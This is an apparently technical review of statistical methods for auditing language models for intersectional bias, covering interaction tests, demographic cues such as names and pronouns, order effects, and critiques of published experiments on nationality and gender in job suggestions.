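Repeating each template more times reduces the random variation between repeats, but not the variation between templates. Suppose the interaction varies between templates with a standard deviation of 6 points. With three templates, the standard error cannot fall below about 3.5 points, however many times the auditor repeats them. With 50 templates, it can fall to about 0.85. The job experiment by Salinas and colleagues repeated each message 50 times, which measured the models' behaviour on those wordings well, but it used only three paraphrases, so it gives limited evidence about other wordings.

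Rahul and colleagues placed invented people in 50 different short scenes and asked 13 open models about them. In all 13 models, the largest effect of a scene on the answers to individual questions was larger than the largest effect of an identity label. When the regression ignored the scenes, the chance of at least one false finding was as high as 23.5% in one model, against a target of 5%. Adding the scene to the regression brought that chance back near the target, and almost all of the interactions they had found remained significant.

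### Why addition alone satisfies the worse-than-each-part rule

Many audits measure how far a combination of attributes is from a reference, such as the overall average or the most privileged group, without calculating an interaction. They call the result intersectional if the combination is further away than each attribute alone. Rahul and colleagues show that this rule cannot distinguish an interaction from two effects that add up. With one outcome, for example, disadvantages of 5 and 10 points add up to 15, which is more than either, even if there is no interaction.

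Audits often measure several outcomes at once, so each attribute's effect has a direction as well as a size. In one example, a model rates women 3 points higher than the reference on anxiety and Muslims 4 points higher on depression. If the effects add, a Muslim woman is 3 points higher on anxiety and 4 points higher on depression, so her distance from the reference is √(3² + 4²) = 5. The rule flags her because 5 is more than 4, the larger of the two separate effects, even though the attributes don't interact.

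The general result takes a few lines. Let u and v be the shifts that the two attributes cause, with u at least as long as v. If the effects add, the combined shift is u + v, and the rule flags it when u + v is longer than u. Comparing squared lengths gives

‖u + v‖² − ‖u‖² = ‖v‖² + 2(u · v)

This is positive whenever u · v is greater than −½‖v‖². When the two shifts are equally long, the condition holds if the angle between them is below 120 degrees, because two equal arrows 120 degrees apart add up to a third of the same length. When one shift is much shorter than the other, the limit is closer to 90 degrees. Two unrelated shifts across many outcomes are usually close to perpendicular, so the rule tends to flag them.

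The rule can also miss a real interaction when the effects oppose each other. Suppose being a woman lowers a score by 10 points and being of nationality B raises it by 10. If the two effects simply added up, women of nationality B would score the same as the reference group. If the model instead scores them 6 points below the reference group, the interaction is −6, but the rule does not flag them because 6 is less than 10.

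### A test against the additive prediction

Rahul and colleagues replace the rule with a test they call the Additive Intersectional Screen. They built it for 10,000 invented Indian personas, each with a gender identity, age, sexual orientation, economic class, religion and caste. They assigned the attributes independently, except that religion had to fit the caste. For each persona, a model answered 82 items from five questionnaires on personality, empathy, anxiety and depression. For one item, the model had to say how far it agreed that "This person is the life of the party."

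The screen first fits a regression that gives every value of every attribute its own effect and has no interaction terms. Each persona's residual is the difference between the model's answers and the regression's prediction. The additive residual distance of a cell is the length of the average residual of the personas in it. If the attributes' effects simply add up, this distance is nearly zero. The regression includes all six attributes because a cell might by chance contain more poor personas than usual. If the regression included only two attributes, the effect of poverty would then look like an interaction.

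Chance alone also produces some distance, so the screen needs to know how much to expect when nothing interacts. It uses a method that the statisticians David Freedman and David Lane proposed in 1983:

1. Split each persona's answers into the part that the additive regression predicts and the residual.
2. Reverse the sign of each persona's residual at random and add it back to the predicted part. The main effects stay as they were. An interaction pushes all the residuals in a cell the same way, so reversing about half of them cancels it.
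3. Fit the regression again and recalculate the distance for every cell. Do this for 2,000 artificial datasets.
4. Standardise the distances, because small cells stray further by chance than large ones.
5. Record the largest standardised distance in each artificial dataset. Flag a real cell only if its own distance exceeds 95% of these maxima.

The last step controls the family-wise error rate, the probability that a set of tests produces at least one false finding. At least 50 personas fell into each of 738 pairwise cells. Testing each cell separately at the usual 5% level would flag about 37 of them even if no attributes interacted.

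Audits that use the worse-than-each-part rule usually rely on a different comparison, equivalent to shuffling the identity labels among the personas. Shuffling removes both the interactions and the main effects. Because real answers contain main effects, they differ from the shuffled ones even when the attributes' effects only add up.

To compare the tests, Rahul and colleagues needed data in which they knew which interactions existed. They took real answers and removed all interactions while keeping each attribute's own effect, so any interaction a test flagged was a false positive. They then added interactions of known size to copies of the data.

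| Test | False cells per dataset (of 738) | Planted interactions found |
|---|---|---|
| Worse-than-each-part rule, shuffled labels | 66.1 | 48% |
| Worse-than-each-part rule, Freedman–Lane method | 0.03 | 32% |
| Additive Intersectional Screen | 0.09 | 84% |

With shuffled labels, the rule produced false findings in every dataset, and only 6% of the cells it flagged in the data with planted interactions were correct. The Freedman–Lane method removed the false alarms, but the rule still missed real interactions because it measures distance from the wrong point. The rule and the screen each found about 90% of the large planted interactions that pointed the same way as the cell's additive shift, but when the interaction was at a right angle to that shift, the screen found 97% and the rule 35%.

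The 84% somewhat overstates how well the screen detects interactions. The planted pattern copied interactions that the screen had already found in real answers, and Rahul and colleagues say this gave it an unfair advantage. When interactions of half a standard deviation were planted in five randomly chosen cells, the screen found 52% of them on the nine questionnaire scales. It found almost none of the interactions of 0.2 standard deviations.

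### What the test found in 13 models

On the nine scales, the screen flagged an average of 22 of the 738 cells per model (3.0%). The worse-than-each-part rule with shuffled labels flagged 52 (7.1%), but only about nine cells per model appeared on both lists, so the rule missed more than half of the interactions the screen found. When Rahul and colleagues used the 82 items separately instead of the nine scales, the screen flagged 7.5%.

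These results are good evidence that many of the combinations an ordinary audit would call intersectional reflect two separate biases. The other 97% of cells may still contain interactions too small for the screen to detect. Some of the flagged cells are also uncertain. When five models answered questions about a new sample of personas, about half of their flagged cells were significant again, though the new sample was half the size, which made interactions harder to detect.

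Gender identity and sexual orientation formed the largest group of interactions in every model. Their 12 cells made up less than 2% of the tests but a third of the flagged interactions. The interaction did not always add to a disadvantage. Most models attributed less anxiety to queer transgender personas than adding the two labels' separate effects would predict, typically by 0.28 points on a scale from 0 to 21.

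To confirm that the labels caused the interactions, Rahul and colleagues wrote counterfactual quartets. Each quartet consists of an original persona, a version with the first label changed, a version with the second changed, and a version with both changed, with everything else the same. For comparison, they used two small changes that they did not expect to interact, from adult to senior citizen and from middle class to upper middle class.

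| Labels changed | Median size of interaction | Models in which it clearly exceeds the yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| Man to transgender person, heterosexual to queer | 2.36 | 13 of 13 |
| Brahmin to Dalit, rich to poor working class | 2.10 | 12 of 13 |
| Man to woman, heterosexual to queer | 0.68 | 5 of 13 |
| Yardstick | 0.47 | – |

The caste and class result is the most useful for other auditors because the main audit had too few personas in those cells to test for an interaction. An auditor who relied on the main audit alone would have missed an interaction nearly as large as the largest one.

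Nationality was not among the six attributes, and every persona was Indian. The nearest comparison is religion crossed with being a man or a woman, which shows little sign of interaction. None of those 12 combinations was significant in more than four of the 13 models, and the combinations for Muslim women and Muslim men were not significant in any. But these results are impressions of someone's personality and mood, so they are weak evidence about how the same models would combine nationality and gender when choosing whom to hire.

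### Rounded answers and changed wording

Rounding answers to a few options can create an interaction between effects that otherwise add up, as can the cutoff between negative and positive film reviews. The rounded answer may stay the same with either label alone but move to the next option with both.

When Rahul and colleagues rounded their artificial answers to the questionnaires' four or five options, the screen flagged at least one false cell in 20% of the datasets, four times the intended rate. That figure doesn't count cells where rounding alone had created a detectable interaction. Counting them as false, as the preregistered plan requires if read literally, raises the rate to 40%. In a control that kept the rounded noise but made the average answers exactly additive, the rate fell to 4.7%. So the test works on rounded data, and the extra flags are real interactions in the answers that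 need not exist in the underlying scores. Audits of approve-or-reject decisions face the same difficulty, because those decisions have only two options.

Rewording the prompts changed the direction of the interactions more than it changed which combinations of attributes interacted. Under the original prompts, 10 of 13 models attributed less anxiety to queer transgender personas than the separate effects of the labels would add up to. Twelve of the models were also tested with three wordings on a smaller sample of 3,000 personas. Seven showed the same pattern under the original wording, five under one rewording and only one under the other. Yet at least two of the four key combinations of gender identity and orientation still showed an interaction in 10 of the 12 models under one rewording and in 8 under the other. An auditor who used a single wording could have correctly found that the attributes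 interact but been wrong about who is worse off.

### Other tests for interactions

Before the screen, researchers had other ways to test whether two effects simply add up. The simplest is per-item regression, which fits a separate equation with an interaction term for each question and uses a stricter threshold because it runs many tests.

MAIHDA, short for multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy, comes from research on health inequality. Evans and colleagues (2018), in *A multilevel approach to modeling health inequalities at the intersection of multiple social identities*, set it against a background of objections by intersectionality theorists to treating disadvantages as a simple sum. MAIHDA starts from the additive regression and gives every cell its own departure from the prediction. It assumes that these departures come from a common distribution,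 and so pulls each one towards zero:

estimated departure = observed departure × τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

Here τ is the typical size of true departures across all cells, σ is the standard deviation of single answers and n is the number of answers in the cell. If τ is 3 points and σ is 50, an observed departure of 10 points becomes 4.2 in a cell with 200 answers and 8.8 in a cell with 2,000, so an observed departure must be larger to stand out in a small cell.

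PERMANOVA (permutational multivariate analysis of variance) tests all the outcomes together, as the screen does, but it gives only one result for each pair of attributes. With 25 nationalities, it could show that nationality and gender interact without identifying the nationality for which they do.

Rahul and colleagues ran all of these on the rounded benchmark, with large planted interactions.

| Test | Datasets with a false finding | Planted interactions found | Flagged cells that were correct |
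|---|---|---|---|
| Additive Intersectional Screen | 20% | 78% | 72% |
| Per-item regression, classical errors | 100% | 86% | 20% |
| Per-item regression, robust errors | 99% | 59% | 20% |
| MAIHDA | 97% | 76% | 28% |
| PERMANOVA | 73% | 73% | 2% |

PERMANOVA's 2% is partly due to the scoring, which counts flagging a pair of attributes as flagging every cell in it. On unrounded answers, per-item regression with robust standard errors, which allow some cells to be noisier than others, produced false findings about as rarely as the screen. It also found 97% of interactions confined to a single question, compared with the screen's 53%, though about half of its flags there were wrong. Audits of nationality and gender often have just one outcome, such as approval, which removes the screen's main advantage. For those audits, a regression with an interaction term, robust standard errors and a correction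 for multiple tests is a reasonable choice.

On the models' real answers, per-item regression, MAIHDA and PERMANOVA gave the same result as the screen for the three strongest interactions between gender identity and orientation, but their results differed for most of the others. HInter's rule for hidden errors did little to resolve these differences, because it flagged nearly every question even in simulated data where the effects only added up.

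### Groups too small to test

All of these methods need enough answers in each cell, and the number of cells grows quickly. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, count 2,592 groups formed by three yes-or-no attributes, a three-valued gender, nine ethnic backgrounds and 12 nationalities or localities, before adding age. In a dataset of real people, many of these groups will have a handful of members, and a fairness score for them is close to meaningless because, for example, a model's accuracy on a group of one can only be 0% or 100%.

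Himmelreich and colleagues argue that a fairness measure should never set a lower standard for disadvantaged groups, should apply one idea of fairness consistently, and should not reward an auditor for having less data. Weighting each group's gap by its share of the data, as Kearns and colleagues do, can violate the last requirement. Suppose a model's accuracy is 85% overall and 15% for one group. If the group is 1% of the data, its weighted gap is 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007, and the model passes a limit of 0.01. If the auditor collects enough data on the group to raise its share to 2%, the weighted gap becomes 0.014 and the same model fails.

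They suggest setting a minimum standard of performance for every group and testing whether the model meets it. An "optimist" presumes the model is fair unless the data show that some group falls below the standard, while a "pessimist" presumes it is unfair until the data show that every group is above it. If the standard is 70% and a group has 50 people, a measured accuracy of 60% for that group would pass the optimist's test, but the pessimist would require about 80%. (These figures ignore the correction for testing many groups.) The optimist's test gives small groups little protection, and the pessimist's may fail a good model for lack of data.

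Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, keep equality as the standard but choose the test according to the group's size. Their method counts the favourable and unfavourable decisions inside and outside the group. If all four counts are at least 30, it uses a large-sample test of the difference in the rates of favourable decisions. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a neutral assumption about the rates, simulates many values consistent with the data and checks whether a difference of zero is plausible.

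The method also shows when a group is too small to test. If a model rejects half of all applicants, at least nine members of a group of 10 must be rejected for the disadvantage to be significant. If it rejects 90% of all applicants, the disadvantage can't be significant in a group of fewer than 35, even if every member is rejected.

Neither of these proposals tests for an interaction. Ferrara and colleagues compare a group with everyone else, and Himmelreich and colleagues compare it with a fixed standard, so both can flag a group whose two disadvantages add up without interacting. Detecting an interaction takes even more data, because the additive prediction has its own margin of error.

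An auditor who writes the prompts is limited by cost. Testing each of the 2,592 groups with 200 prompts would take 518,400 prompts, and the yes-or-no results for each group would still have a margin of error of about 7 points either way. When the auditor already suspects a particular combination, counterfactual quartets need fewer prompts because they test only the four groups being compared.

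## How nationality and gender are signalled to a model

A prompt conveys a person's nationality and gender through cues, which are pieces of text that signal these attributes. Most cues convey several things, and some are more reliable for one nationality than for another. Such cues can produce an apparent interaction between nationality and gender, or hide a real one, because the tests for an interaction assume that a prompt about a Colombian woman conveys that she is Colombian and a woman, and nothing else that affects the answer.

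### What each cue carries

The simplest cue for nationality is a statement such as "the applicant is Colombian". It is hard to miss and does not reveal the applicant's gender. But people rarely mention facts that they consider irrelevant, so the mention itself may affect the answer. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, suggest that when users state an attribute, models treat it as relevant to the answer. A stated nationality can also raise doubts about whether a person has the right to work or speaks the language well.

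Pronouns are the cleanest cue for gender in English, because "she" conveys little else. They only work when the prompt describes someone other than the user, since "I" has no gender. They also don't work in languages such as Persian, which uses the same pronoun for "he" and "she".

A name can signal nationality, gender, ethnicity, religion and class together. Replacing "Paolo" with "Hussein" keeps the gender but changes both the likely nationality and the likely religion, so a name swap can't isolate nationality. Many names also don't belong to one country. *Obscured but Not Erased* (Pelosio, Batra and colleagues, 2025) points out that Mohammed is now among the most commonly registered names in the UK. Names also vary in how strongly they signal race. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) cites evidence that people perceive a name as less strongly racial if it is common among highly educated mothers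 of that racial group.

Dialogue history, meaning the user's earlier conversation with the model, is a more realistic cue because chatbots often have it. It also brings in the topic, length and tone of that conversation. In one example from *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026), the history meant to signal a Black man was a question about converting a Cadillac Escalade to electric power. Adding a history raised the average prompt length from 42 words to 182 or 288, depending on the source of the conversations, and made the text more positive and polite.

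The language of the prompt is a weak cue for nationality. Spanish, for example, is an official language in about 20 countries. Language can also affect whether a prompt signals gender. An English prompt about "my friend" leaves the friend's gender open until a pronoun appears, but in Spanish the user has to choose between *amigo* and *amiga*. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) separated the effects of language and stated country by combining them in different ways. Naming the country shifted answers strongly towards collectivist values in all three models. For Claude, writing the prompt in the country's language shifted them further. The size of the country effect is uncertain because the comparison prompts, which were in English and named no country, covered only the United States.

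### How names can create or hide an interaction

Models recognise gender much better from some countries' names than from others'. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, asked three models for the gender of 10,000 Chinese given names in Pinyin, the standard spelling in Latin letters. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen 2.5 7B each gave a gender for about 8% of the names, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so for 28%. In a mostly Western sample of political scientists, the same models were correct for about 97% to 98% of the people they labelled. The Chinese sample deliberately included many ambiguous names, so the difference would be smaller for an auditor who chose clearly gendered names.

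Choosing names that signal gender is harder in some languages than in others. *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) reports that two widely used tools for assigning gender to names disagreed on 13.2% of Persian names and 3.5% of English ones.

Suppose that when a model knows an applicant's gender, it approves 60% of men and 50% of women, whether they come from country A or country B. Nationality and gender therefore don't interact. The auditor signals both attributes with names. The model recognises the gender of every name from A but only half of the names from B, and it approves 55% of applicants whose gender it can't tell. The approval rates for B are then

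men: 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 55 = 57.5%

women: 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 55 = 52.5%

| | Men | Women | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| Country B | 57.5% | 52.5% | 5 points |

The audit finds an interaction of (52.5 − 57.5) − (50 − 60) = +5 points, so the model appears less biased against women from B. The rates are correct for applicants with these names. But the gap is smaller only because the model does not recognise the gender of some names, and it would be 10 points if the applications stated each person's gender.

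The same names can hide an interaction. Suppose the model approves 60% of men and 40% of women from B when it can identify their gender, and 50% of both when it can't. The true gender gap is 20 points in B and 10 in A, an interaction of −10. If the model can't identify the gender of half the names from B, it approves 55% of the men and 45% of the women. The measured gap is then 10 points in both countries, and the measured interaction is zero.

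In these examples, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by the share of names whose gender the model recognises. Gemini recognises 28% of Chinese names, so a true gap of 10 points would be measured as less than 3. This assumes that when a model doesn't label a name's gender, that gender also has no effect on its decisions, which may not be true.

Something similar happens when people make the decisions. Wang, Cervantez and colleagues (2026), in *The Legibility Gap*, asked 750 Americans to pick scholars for an advertising campaign. They then told some participants what percentage of their picks were women and asked everyone for one more pick. The feedback raised the share choosing a Western woman from 10.8% to 21.1%. The share choosing an Eastern woman rose only from 8.2% to 10.8%, an increase that could be due to chance.

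In a second experiment, participants from China and South Korea responded in much the same way. The feedback raised how often they chose Western women from 7.8% to 17.7%, but Eastern women only from 8.1% to 9.0%, so unfamiliarity with Eastern names doesn't seem to explain the difference. Wang and colleagues conclude that the feedback did little for Eastern women because their names lose their gender cues when spelled in English. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, and stating every scholar's gender would be a better test.

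### When different cues give different answers

Two studies from January 2026 tested whether different cues for the same group lead to the same conclusion about bias. Tonneau and colleagues used 14.8 million prompts in which a user asks whether to see a doctor, what starting salary to request, or whether someone has broken the law. They chose questions whose correct answer doesn't depend on the user's race or gender. They signalled the user's race (Black or white) and gender (male or female) through names, dialogue history or an explicit statement, and also used African American English as a cue for race. The models were LLaMA-3.1 8B, OLMo2-7B and GPT-5.2.

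The choice of cue affected the answers more than the choice of group. For each question, the researchers measured how much a cue changed the answer compared with no cue. These changes correlated at 0.98 between Black and white users signalled by the same cue, but at 0.66 between different cues for the same race.

In eight of the nine combinations of three tasks and three models, at least two cues gave opposite gender gaps, one favouring women and the other favouring men, with 95% confidence intervals that didn't overlap. The count for race was also eight of nine. Many of these reversals are small, and were detectable because the experiment was so large. In GPT-5.2's salary advice, for example, the ratio of women's to men's recommended salaries ranged from 0.999 to 1.007 across cues.

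Tonneau and colleagues also compared each cue's result with the majority result for the same task and model. The two disagreed in 22.6% of cases for gender and 32.4% for race. These figures include cases where one result shows a gap and the other shows none, so it is too strong to describe them, as the paper does, as how often an audit with one cue would get the direction of the gap wrong.

Part of the explanation is that models often miss the subtler cues. Tonneau and colleagues asked each model to guess the user's race from the same prompts. GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99% of the time from an explicit statement, 9% to 36% of the time from names, depending on the list, and less than 1% of the time from dialogue history. But a cue can change the answer even if the model doesn't identify the group. OLMo2 never classified a user as Black from dialect, yet dialect produced larger gaps in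 its answers than in those of the other two models.

Weeber and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini and two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. They used names, explicit statements and chat histories as signals, with two versions of each. The names and statements appeared either in the user's message or in the system prompt, the background instructions a model receives before the conversation. The chat histories came from either real people or language models. The tasks included giving medical, legal and salary advice, fact-checking medical claims, judging personal disputes from Reddit and writing about political issues.

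In tests of 24 combinations, each pairing a task with gender, race or age, names in the system prompt produced a significant difference between groups in one combination, and explicit statements in the user's message did so in 20. Chat histories from real people, the most natural of these cues, did so in nine. Yet answers under different cues were strongly correlated, at 0.91 to 0.96. The question itself determines most of the answer, so two cues can produce very similar answers overall and still differ in the small gaps they produce between groups.

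Reversals were less common than in the experiment by Tonneau and colleagues, partly because Weeber and colleagues pooled the results of the seven models. In 10 of their 96 comparisons between two groups on one task, different cues produced significant gaps in opposite directions. The only one of these between men and women was on questions about government benefits. The models answered "yes" 2.4 points more often for women than for men when the user stated a gender, but 1.2 points less often when the cue was a chat history written by a language model.

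There is good evidence that cues can reverse a gender gap. But neither study measured how often cues reverse an interaction between nationality and gender, because neither compared nationalities, and Weeber and colleagues varied only one attribute at a time.

### Replacing nationalities with names

Pelosio and colleagues compared two cues for nationality: stating it and using a person's name. They adapted the nationality questions in BBQ, a benchmark that tests whether models fall back on stereotypes. In one question, an estate agent is selling two homes, one owned by an Indian family and one by an Iraqi family, and the model has to say which is hard to sell because it smells. The text doesn't reveal the answer, so the only correct response is "unknown". The researchers replaced the stated nationalities with names, so that the homes belong to Santhosh's family and Hussein's family. They chose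 five male and five female names for each nationality and produced 9,240 prompts.

The bias score combines how often a model wrongly picks someone with how often that pick fits the stereotype:

bias = (1 − accuracy) × (2 × share of picks that fit the stereotype − 1)

A score of zero means the model makes no mistakes or its mistakes go equally in both directions. These results are for questions whose answer is "unknown".

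| Model | Accuracy, nationality stated | Accuracy, names | Bias, nationality stated | Bias, names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 96.6% | 3.5% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 81.2% | 85.7% | 10.2% | 1.4% |
| Claude Sonnet | 82.2% | 88.4% | 10.7% | 3.5% |
| Claude Haiku | 38.1% | 40.6% | 29.0% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90.5% | 93.6% | 4.6% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 83.9% | 85.2% | 5.7% | 2.7% |

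Names reduced the bias score by more than half in every model, while accuracy rose only slightly. Claude Haiku, for example, made only 4% fewer errors, but those errors fitted the stereotype much less often. When the text did reveal the answer, bias was below 3% with either cue.

The models may have appeared less biased when given names because they did not link many of the names to the intended nationality, in which case their wrong guesses had no particular reason to match the stereotype. The result therefore doesn't show that they are less biased against people whose nationality they infer from a name. The names also introduced gender. Where the original question left gender open, the researchers picked male and female names at random and averaged the results, which would hide any interaction between nationality and gender. All six models are old by late 2026, so the sizes of these effects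 may not apply to current ones.

### Order effects and ties

The order in which candidates are listed can matter as much as the cues. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) found in *Can AI Judge You?* that the order of two résumés significantly changed which one a model chose. Vohra and Ravikiran found that the first-listed candidate had an advantage at least comparable to any demographic effect.

An order effect can look like an interaction between nationality and gender. Suppose an auditor always lists a man from country A first, then a woman from A, a man from country B and a woman from B. If the first position adds 4 points to a score and nothing else matters, men from A score 4 points higher than the other three groups. The gender gap is 4 points in A and zero in B, so the auditor finds a 4-point interaction. Rotating the order so that each group appears equally often in each position removes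 this false interaction.

Names also need to be balanced across applications. When Vohra and Ravikiran tested a reworded instruction, their schedule paired Black names with weaker applications. The instruction seemed to put Black-named applicants about a third of a standard deviation behind white-named ones, but the gap almost vanished when the researchers compared names on the same applications.

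Ties cause the opposite problem, because they can hide effects. If a model ties all four combinations of nationality and gender, the measured main effects and the interaction are all zero. The models in that experiment did this when the applications were otherwise identical, but they never tied all the candidates when the applications differed in quality. Forbidding ties doesn't help, since a model that has to rank identical applications may rank them in the order they were presented.

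The format of the task can also change which group ranks lowest. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) used résumés that had no names and signalled ethnicity and gender through sociocultural details. Indian candidates ranked lowest when models compared résumés directly, but Malay women ranked lowest when models scored résumés and drew up a shortlist.

### Combining several cues in one audit

An auditor can separate these explanations by testing every combination of nationality and gender with several sets of cues. Three versions of each application would cover the main possibilities:

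- a stated nationality and a pronoun, with no name
- a name alone
- the same name with a pronoun

If an interaction appears with the name alone but disappears when the auditor adds a pronoun, the model probably failed to infer gender from some names. If it remains with the pronoun but disappears when the application states the nationality instead of giving a name, the more likely cause is something else the names signal, such as religion or class. With 25 nationalities and two genders, these three conditions require 150 versions of each application. Auditors should use several names for each group, which increases the number further.

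It also helps to ask the model separately which nationality and gender each name suggests. *Fairness Is Not Enough* describes a similar check for ethnicity and gender, in which every model classified the names as intended. But neither passing nor failing this check establishes how a cue affects a model's decisions, as OLMo2's response to dialect shows.

The auditor should report each cue's result separately and test any difference between them. An interaction that is significant with names but not with stated nationality may be about the same size with both cues. Detecting a difference between two interactions takes four times as much data as detecting a single interaction of the same size.

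If an interaction appears only when names signal nationality and gender, it is a finding about those names. It still matters for a hiring system that sees applicants' names, but it doesn't show that the model would treat women of the same nationality the same way if their applications stated their nationality and gender.

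## What experiments on nationality and gender together have found

At least six studies have varied nationality and gender in the same prompts. The tasks were suggesting jobs, interpreting pronouns, naming emotions, choosing between immigrants and responding to a moral dilemma. None reports a test of whether the effects of nationality and gender simply add together. But three publish results for every combination, so readers can calculate the gender gap within each nationality. All the models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and the effects may differ in size in current ones.

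### Job suggestions and the case of Mexico

Salinas and colleagues ran the earliest experiment, about the laid-off friend, on ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA. They chose the countries by asking ChatGPT for a list of common nationalities, which included no African country. ChatGPT produced 614 different job titles and LLaMA 6,106, among them "Bed Warmer" and "Arabian Princess". A clustering program sorted ChatGPT's titles into 17 groups and LLaMA's into 19.

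The largest effect was for Mexico. Under two of the three wordings, more than 90% of ChatGPT's answers for every other country included work in software, engineering or quality assurance. For Mexico, the figure was below 15% under all three. Under two wordings, ChatGPT also suggested driving, warehouse and labouring jobs over 20 percentage points more often to men than to women. LLaMA's largest gender gap was below 10 points.

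One apparent interaction is weaker evidence than it looks. ChatGPT suggested software work about equally to men and women from most countries, but more often to Mexican women than to Mexican men, and in some cases only to the women. Salinas and colleagues measured this by the share of a job's suggestions that went to men, which can differ between countries even when the gender gap in percentage points is the same. Suppose ChatGPT suggests software work to 44 of 50 men and 50 of 50 women from one country, and to 3 of 50 men and 9 of 50 women from Mexico. The gap is 12 percentage points in both countries, so nationality and gender don't interact on that scale, but men receive 47% of the suggestions in the first country and only 25% in Mexico. When a job appears in over 90% of answers, the men's share has to be close to half.

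The salaries are easier to interpret. Salinas and colleagues asked for the average pay of each suggested job and published the median for every combination of country and gender. These are some of the medians, in thousands of dollars.

| | ChatGPT, men | ChatGPT, women | LLaMA, men | LLaMA, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 30 | 29 | 45 | 43 |
| Spain | 89 | 89 | 67 | 50 |
| Russia | 87 | 85 | 60 | 67 |
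| United Kingdom | 90 | 106 | 62 | 62 |
| Average of the 18 countries other than Mexico | 92.5 | 93.3 | 65.9 | 61.7 |

ChatGPT's median pay figure for Mexican men is $62,500 below the average for men from the other countries, and its median for Mexican women is $64,300 below the average for women. The interaction is the difference between these shortfalls, about $1,800. In LLaMA, the shortfall is $20,900 for men and $18,700 for women, so the interaction is about $2,200, with men losing more. The strongest nationality bias in the study therefore lowered pay by nearly the same amount for men and women, and adding the separate effects of nationality and gender would have predicted the medians almost exactly.

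The gender gap varies more among the other countries, at least in LLaMA. Its median salary for Spanish women is $17,000 lower than for Spanish men, while its median for Russian women is $7,000 higher than for Russian men. Salinas and colleagues considered LLaMA the fairer model across nationalities, which is true of average pay by country but not of the gender gaps within countries. Some of this variation is probably chance, because LLaMA's salaries were very spread out, with a few above $1 million. The published medians have no margins of error.

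ChatGPT's one large gap, $16,000 in favour of British women, may also be less meaningful than it seems. Apart from Mexico's, nearly all of its medians are either between $85,000 and $93,000 or between $101,000 and $106,000, so a small change in the mix of jobs could move a median from one range to the other.

### Twenty-five countries, four pronouns and three languages

Forcada Rodríguez and colleagues turned this into a much larger experiment. They used 26 countries, three of them African, and left out the one where the friend currently lived, so each version had 25 countries of origin. The English prompts used "he", "she", singular "they" and "xe", a newer gender-neutral pronoun. The Spanish and German prompts also used four pronouns each, two of them non-binary. In the English prompts, the friend lived in the United States or the United Kingdom; in the Spanish prompts, the United States,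 Spain or Mexico; and in the German prompts, the United States or Germany.

The five models all came from the Llama family and had 7 or 8 billion parameters:

- Llama 2
- Alpaca, a version of Llama 2 with further training to follow instructions
- Latxa, a version of Llama 2 with further training on Basque, a language without grammatical gender
- Llama 3
- Llama 3 Instruct, a version of Llama 3 for following instructions and holding conversations

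Only the two Llama 3 models answered in all three languages. For each language and host country, a model answered each of three wordings 50 times for all 100 combinations of country and pronoun, giving 15,000 answers. Twenty such sets make 300,000 answers in total.

Another language model, Command R+, extracted the job titles and sorted them into 22 categories from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. When people sorted a random sample of 250 titles, they chose the same category 87.6% of the time.

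Forcada Rodríguez and colleagues then measured bias as the distance between a model's suggestions and a perfectly even distribution. Their main measure, the L2 norm, is the ordinary straight-line distance:

distance = √((p₁ − 1/k)² + (p₂ − 1/k)² + … + (pₖ − 1/k)²)

Here k is the number of categories and p₁ to pₖ are their shares. The other measure, Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares the same two distributions using logarithms. The two measures ranked the results almost identically, with a correlation above 0.99, which the researchers take as confirming that the results are reliable. But both measures compare the results with an even distribution, so their agreement isn't evidence that an even distribution is the right standard.

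Llama 3 Instruct had the lowest bias scores for country, gender and the two together, while Llama 3 and Latxa had high scores. Llama 2 linked Japan and Mexico with food preparation and serving, and several models gave low-prestige service jobs disproportionately to people from countries such as Colombia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Changing the country where the friend was living had no consistent effect.

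The language of the prompt mattered more. In both Llama 3 models, results were more even with Spanish prompts than with English or German ones, which is surprising because Spanish marks gender more often than English does. Forcada Rodríguez and colleagues suggest that the models may give pronouns less weight in Spanish because speakers usually leave them out, but they did not test this. Latxa's scores were up to four times as high as Llama 2's when the friend lived in the United States, although the researchers had expected its training on Basque to make it less gendered. Latxa was built from a mostly English model and received only English prompts, so little can be concluded about Basque from this result.

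They conclude that instruction training reduces bias, but some of the difference in scores may come from the number of answers. The ordinary Llama 3 often failed to suggest any job, and produced only 7,837 suggestions in English, against 281,124 from Llama 3 Instruct. Even an unbiased model's suggestions would differ from an even distribution by chance, and this chance difference shrinks with the square root of the sample size. If the suggestions were independent, it would be about six times as large for Llama 3 as for Llama 3 Instruct.

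### Whether the biases compound

Forcada Rodríguez and colleagues write that the biases they found were "not simply additive but compounded". The paper doesn't calculate what bias to expect if the effects of nationality and gender were simply added, or fit a regression with an interaction term, so the claim depends on its distance scores and examples.

The distance scores aren't enough to answer the question. Suppose a model suggests only two kinds of work, service jobs and professional jobs, so an even distribution is 50% of each. The table shows two possible patterns of bias.

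| | Men of A | Women of A | Men of B | Women of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects that add: share of service jobs | 50% | 60% | 60% | 70% |
| Distance from an even split | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Opposite gender gaps: share of service jobs | 40% | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| Distance from an even split | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

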